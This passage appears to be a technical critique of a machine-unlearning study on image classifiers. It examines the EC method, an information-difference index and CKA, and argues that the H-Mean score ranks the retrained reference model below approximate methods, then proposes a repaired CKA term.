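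Small auxiliary networks estimate mutual information from the features, because it can't be measured directly. Lee and colleagues trained these networks for up to five epochs on each of the last three blocks of a ResNet-50. The estimate is least reliable when the original and retrained models hold similar amounts of information, because the denominator is then small and magnifies any error.

One extreme result shows why an index of 1 can represent quite a small difference between the original and retrained models. The Swin-T network that SCAR ruined while removing 100 random ImageNet-1K classes had an index of 6.132. The paper prints absolute values, and a ruined network presumably holds less information than a retrained one, so the true value should be −6.132. If SCAR had erased all the information, the retrained model would hold 6.132/7.132, or 86%, of what the original held. If some information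 survived, the share is higher. This Swin-T had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so the figure doesn't carry over to networks trained from scratch.

### Unlearning at four depths

Lee and colleagues designed EC to change the encoder directly. A ResNet-50 has four stages of layers. EC attaches a small auxiliary network to each of the first three and uses the ordinary last layer at the fourth. At each of these four points, one loss pulls the features of forget images towards those of retain images, and another trains a classifier on the retain images with their true labels. With $l$ for the stage, the total is

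$$L=\sum_{l=1}^{4}w_l\bigl(1.5\,L_{\text{pull}}^{\,l}+1.5\,L_{\text{retain}}^{\,l}\bigr),\qquad w=(0.2,\,0.4,\,0.8,\,1.0).$$

The weights grow with depth because later layers hold more of what distinguishes one class from another.

For each pair of one forget image and one retain image, the pull loss is the negative cosine similarity of their features, divided by a temperature of 0.07. Unlike SCRUB's forget term, it has a lower limit, since the similarity can't exceed 1. But it averages over all retain images in the batch, so it pulls a rottweiler as hard towards teapots as towards other dogs. A retrained model would probably place the rottweiler's features near those of other dogs.

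These results are for 100 random ImageNet-1K classes and ResNet-50. CKA here compares each model with the original on test images of the removed classes.

| | CKA with the original | IDI, absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 86.2 | 0 |
| DELETE | 97.2 | 0.726 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 96.0 | 0.778 |
| DUCK | 90.2 | 0.538 |
| COLA | 89.3 | 0.867 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 69.5 | 0.403 |
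| SCRUB | 52.6 | 0.702 |
| EC | 38.7 | 0.051 |
| SalUn | 9.1 | 0.421 |
| Random labelling | 3.4 | 0.508 |

EC's index of 0.051 is far better than SCRUB's 0.702 and the 0.403 of contrastive unlearning, the single-layer method that EC extends. By CKA, however, EC changed the features too much, leaving them 61 points short of identical to the original's, compared with 14 points for retraining. The index measures only how much the features reveal about the forget set, while CKA responds to any change in how the network arranges the images, so EC seems to leave about the right amount of information in a rather different network.

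A retrieval example favours EC, though it involves only one picture. The second-nearest image to a picture of a rottweiler was a Labrador retriever in both the EC and the retrained model, but a coonhound in the original.

SCRUB's features had changed more than the retrained model's but still had an index of 0.702, so distance from the original is a poor measure of forgetting. The low values for SalUn and random labelling are even less informative, because both networks were ruined and, without signs on the values, we can't tell whether they kept too much information or too little. COLA has the worst index, although Jeon and colleagues designed it together with the index and reported good values for it. Their ImageNet-1K experiment removed 5 classes rather than 100.

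EC's advantage also varies with the task. On CIFAR-100, EC had an index of 0.291 and SCRUB 0.577, where lower is better. SCRUB did better on the 100 bird-like classes, with 0.031 to EC's 0.203, though EC kept 9 points more retain accuracy. On Swin-T, EC scored 0.477, only slightly better than pseudo-labelling at 0.522.

The method requires a lot of computation before unlearning begins. Lee and colleagues trained the auxiliary networks for 80 epochs on the full dataset, using four graphics cards, while retraining the whole ResNet-50 takes 182 epochs. A developer could do this preparation before any deletion request arrives, but it adds a lot to the computation needed for a single removal.

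### Scoring the retrained model

Lee and colleagues rank the methods by H-Mean, a harmonic mean of nine terms on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{H-Mean}=\frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9}1/s_i}.$$

Three of the terms come from a nearest-neighbour test on Office-Home, CUB and DomainNet-126. The test measures whether the encoder is still useful for other tasks. It labels each image by a vote among the five training images with the most similar features.

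The paper gives no H-Mean for the retrained model, but its tables contain everything needed to calculate one.

| Term | Retrained | SCRUB | EC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 − forget accuracy | 100 | 98.8 | 100 |
| 100 − test-forget accuracy | 100 | 98.9 | 100 |
| Retain accuracy | 84.5 | 67.5 | 72.6 |
| Test-retain accuracy | 77.6 | 65.7 | 73.8 |
| 100 − gap to retrained, Office-Home | 100 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
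| 100 − gap to retrained, CUB | 100 | 94.4 | 96.0 |
| 100 − gap to retrained, DomainNet-126 | 100 | 99.7 | 97.8 |
| 100 − CKA with the original | 13.8 | 47.4 | 61.3 |
| 100 × (1 − absolute IDI) | 100 | 29.8 | 94.9 |
| H-Mean | 57.3 | 66.3 | 85.8 |

Written out for the retrained model, the calculation is

$$\frac{9}{6\times\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{84.47}+\frac{1}{77.62}+\frac{1}{13.81}}\approx\frac{9}{0.157}\approx 57.3.$$

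The model used as the standard for success would rank fifth, behind EC, contrastive unlearning, SCRUB and even SalUn, whose retain accuracy was 39.8%. It matches or beats SCRUB on every term except CKA. Because a harmonic mean depends mostly on its smallest values, CKA alone contributes almost half of the sum in the denominator.

The same thing happens, less dramatically, in the paper's other experiments. CIFAR-100 has six terms, since the paper leaves out the nearest-neighbour tests there.

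| | Retrained | SCRUB | EC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, random classes | 57.3 | 66.3 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet-1K, bird-like classes | 67.3 | 64.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet-1K, random classes, Swin-T | 50.4 | 40.8 | 62.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.7 | 55.2 | 71.2 |

EC scores better than the retrained model every time, even though it is meant to approximate that model, so the score doesn't measure how good the approximation is. The CKA term improves with any distance from the original network and is best when the two have nothing in common, but retraining on 900 of the same 1,000 classes produces a network similar to the original.

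A simple repair is to score how far each method's CKA lies from the retrained model's 86.2, in either direction. With that change and the other eight terms as they are, the results for random ImageNet-1K classes become:

| | Published H-Mean | With the repaired CKA term |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 57.3 (calculated) | 95.0 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 70.7 | 84.5 |
| EC | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| DUCK | 44.7 | 81.5 |
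| DELETE | 19.2 | 72.6 |
| SCRUB | 66.3 | 69.4 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 24.2 | 67.9 |
| SalUn | 59.6 | 49.0 |

EC's 15-point lead over contrastive unlearning disappears, and DUCK comes within about two points of EC. DELETE overtakes SCRUB. Pseudo-labelling still scores low, but for a more legitimate reason, which is its index of 0.778. The correction is still crude, because two networks can be equally far from the original in different directions. Measuring CKA against the retrained model itself would be better.

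Kim and colleagues use that version in their own combined score, H-LR, so the retrained model scores a perfect 1. A milder problem is that H-LR hardly penalises an untouched encoder. The original encoder would get about 0.81 on the feature half of the score, compared with 0.84 for pseudo-labelling and 0.85 for DUCK. With a new last layer that matched DUCK's accuracies, its total would be about 0.88, against 0.89 for pseudo-labelling and 0.90 for DUCK. When no retrained model is available, Kim and colleagues suggest using CKA with the original model instead. The H-Mean results are a reason not to do that, at least if lower CKA always counts as better.

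The flaw does more harm when methods are tuned to maximise the score. If a harsher version of pseudo-labelling lowered both retain accuracies by 20 points and CKA with the original from 96 to 60, and nothing else changed, its H-Mean would rise from 24 to 58. Tuning would then select it over the version that works. Since Lee and colleagues tuned every method towards H-Mean, some of their baselines may have lost accuracy this way. DUCK's retain accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 74.6% in the earlier study, which tuned towards H-LR. Pseudo-labelling and SCRUB had almost the same accuracy in both studies, so the choice of score seems to have made little difference to their accuracy on random classes.
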